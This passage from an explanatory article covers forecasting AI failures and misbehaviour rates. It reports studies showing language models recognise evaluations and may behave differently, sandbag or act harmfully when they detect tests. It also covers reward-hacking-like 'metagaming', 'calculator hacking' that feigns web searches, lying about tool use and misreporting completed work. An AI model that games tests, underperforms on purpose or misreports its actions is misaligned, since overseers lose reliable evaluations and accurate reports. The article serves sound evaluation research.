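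The table gives each method's AUROC for separating the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from known tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

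The word embeddings place questions with similar wording close together, so they come closest to the ordinary argument from resemblance. They worked well on known tasks but were no better than guessing on new benchmarks. Questions with similar wording can differ greatly in difficulty, so the demand ratings probably capture a more useful kind of resemblance. Using a benchmark's average score as the forecast for every question yields an AUROC of 0.5, even on familiar questions.

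An AUROC of 0.75 means that the wrong answer had the higher forecast in a quarter of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer. However, the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual share of successes on new benchmarks was about 4 percentage points, compared with 11 for the embeddings and 12 for the fine-tuned model. The gap on any single benchmark may be larger, because overestimates on some benchmarks can cancel out underestimates on others.

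These forecasts lost the most accuracy for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on known tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. If a model succeeds at nearly every level of demand in the data, the data can't show where it starts to fail, and this problem gets worse as models improve. They also note that 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands untested.

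Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the 2026 version of the paper, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed on unfamiliar tasks. It doesn't explain how the researchers separated familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones. High accuracy is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because a forecaster who always predicted success for GPT-4o would have been right on 71% of the questions in the 2025 version.

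### Models can tell tests from real use

Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models can often recognise a test. They gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of nine models had an AUROC of 0.83, or 0.95 on transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task.

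Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer models and 746 transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions per transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to come from a real need, and counted how many answers suggested the transcript was from an evaluation. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three families of closed models they tested, the newest model did best.

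The exact figures depend on the method and on which model wrote the replies in the transcripts from real use. Questions that worked well for one model could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08, and all the judges found Claude's replies more typical of real use than those of GPT or Gemini models. Li and colleagues also took the transcripts from public collections, which are unlikely to match any company's actual traffic.

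Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 respond to real ChatGPT conversations and to several tests, then asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify the results. They also used a monitor to look for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone will check or score the answer.

| Source | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
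| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.9% | 0.8% |

The difference between these rates is a lower limit on the total variation distance between test and use. For OpenAI-Proof QA, the shares classified as tests are 98.9% and 5.4%, so the distance is at least about 0.93. The total variation bound then allows the error to change by about 93 percentage points or more, which makes the bound practically useless.

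A large distance doesn't show that the error has changed, because a difference like the scanner's speck need not affect a good model's output. GPT-5.2 mostly recognised tests from similarly superficial signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". If a model solves an equation the same way whether or not it comes from an exam, these signs don't affect its error rate.

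Differences between tests and real conversations matter much more if the model's behaviour depends on them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it classifies as real, and never in those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of tests correctly and misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, it will misbehave in 0.02% of tests and 1.9% of real conversations, a rate 95 times as high. Running more tests would only make the 0.02% estimate more precise. A check for unfamiliar inputs might also fail to flag the real conversations, because the difference that changes the model's behaviour can be very small.

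The table also shows that a model able to recognise a test may not act on it. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all the AIME problems when asked, but the monitor found metagaming in only 1.5% of its answers. Li and colleagues likewise measured only what models can recognise when asked. They treat this as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal signals of being in a test, and its behaviour on safety tests changed too. OpenAI also writes that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A model that detects a test may behave better, underperform on purpose, or do something harmful because it treats the situation as having no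 real consequences.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) concludes that results from tests a model can recognise can still be informative, but that evaluators should limit what they claim from them. A low rate of misbehaviour in such tests is evidence about the model's behaviour in those tests, and applying it to ordinary use requires further evidence that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't recognise a test.

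### Tests drawn from real traffic

Building tests from real conversations is one way to reduce both problems. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, took recent conversations with one model, removed its last reply, and had a newer model write that reply instead. An automated grader then counted how often the newer model misbehaved. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

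In the main study, researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, such as producing sexual content or lying about using tools. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier GPT-5 models. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

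Challenging Prompts is an existing set of tests made from real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional tests come from real traffic in this way. Selecting prompts that caused failures changes the distribution, so the failure rate on them isn't an estimate of the rate in use. In a comparison on 13 cases where the actual rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

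The simulation did not clearly beat the much simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average. It did better for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because the simple forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows in advance which categories will change that much.

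Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of these errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite its own replies in conversations from its own deployment. Because the users' messages came from that deployment, any large difference between the estimated and actual rates had to come from the simulated environment, for example from tools that didn't work as they did in production. The simulated environment was the main cause of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the change in conversations between the two models' deployments would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5.

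That is encouraging for error estimates from recent use, but it concerns successive versions of one product. Williams and colleagues warn that a new kind of tool or application could change the conversations much more. Their sample also left out business customers, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files. Even a sample this large is unlikely to contain the rarest failures.

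The forecasts also depend on the grader. An ordinary benchmark comes with correct answers, but real conversations don't. The study used the same grader before and after release, so if the grader missed half of all lies both times, the forecast could match the measured rate even though both rates were half the true one.

Only developers have recent private traffic, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could use WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, instead. They had recent OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 WildChat conversations. For three GPT-5 models, the misalignment rates in these replies were on average within about a factor of three of the actual rates, although the conversations were two to three years old. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was a factor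 of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.8 with recent traffic.

WildChat worked much less well for misbehaviour connected with longer tasks and tools, such as misrepresenting how much work the model had completed. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six such categories as for the others. The size of that ratio is uncertain, because it can't come from the same calculation as the average error factor of 3.6 they give for all eight misalignment categories. Larger errors make sense for these six categories, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages. More conversations of this kind would make the estimate for short chats more precise, but would provide little evidence about how a model behaves during a long task with tools.
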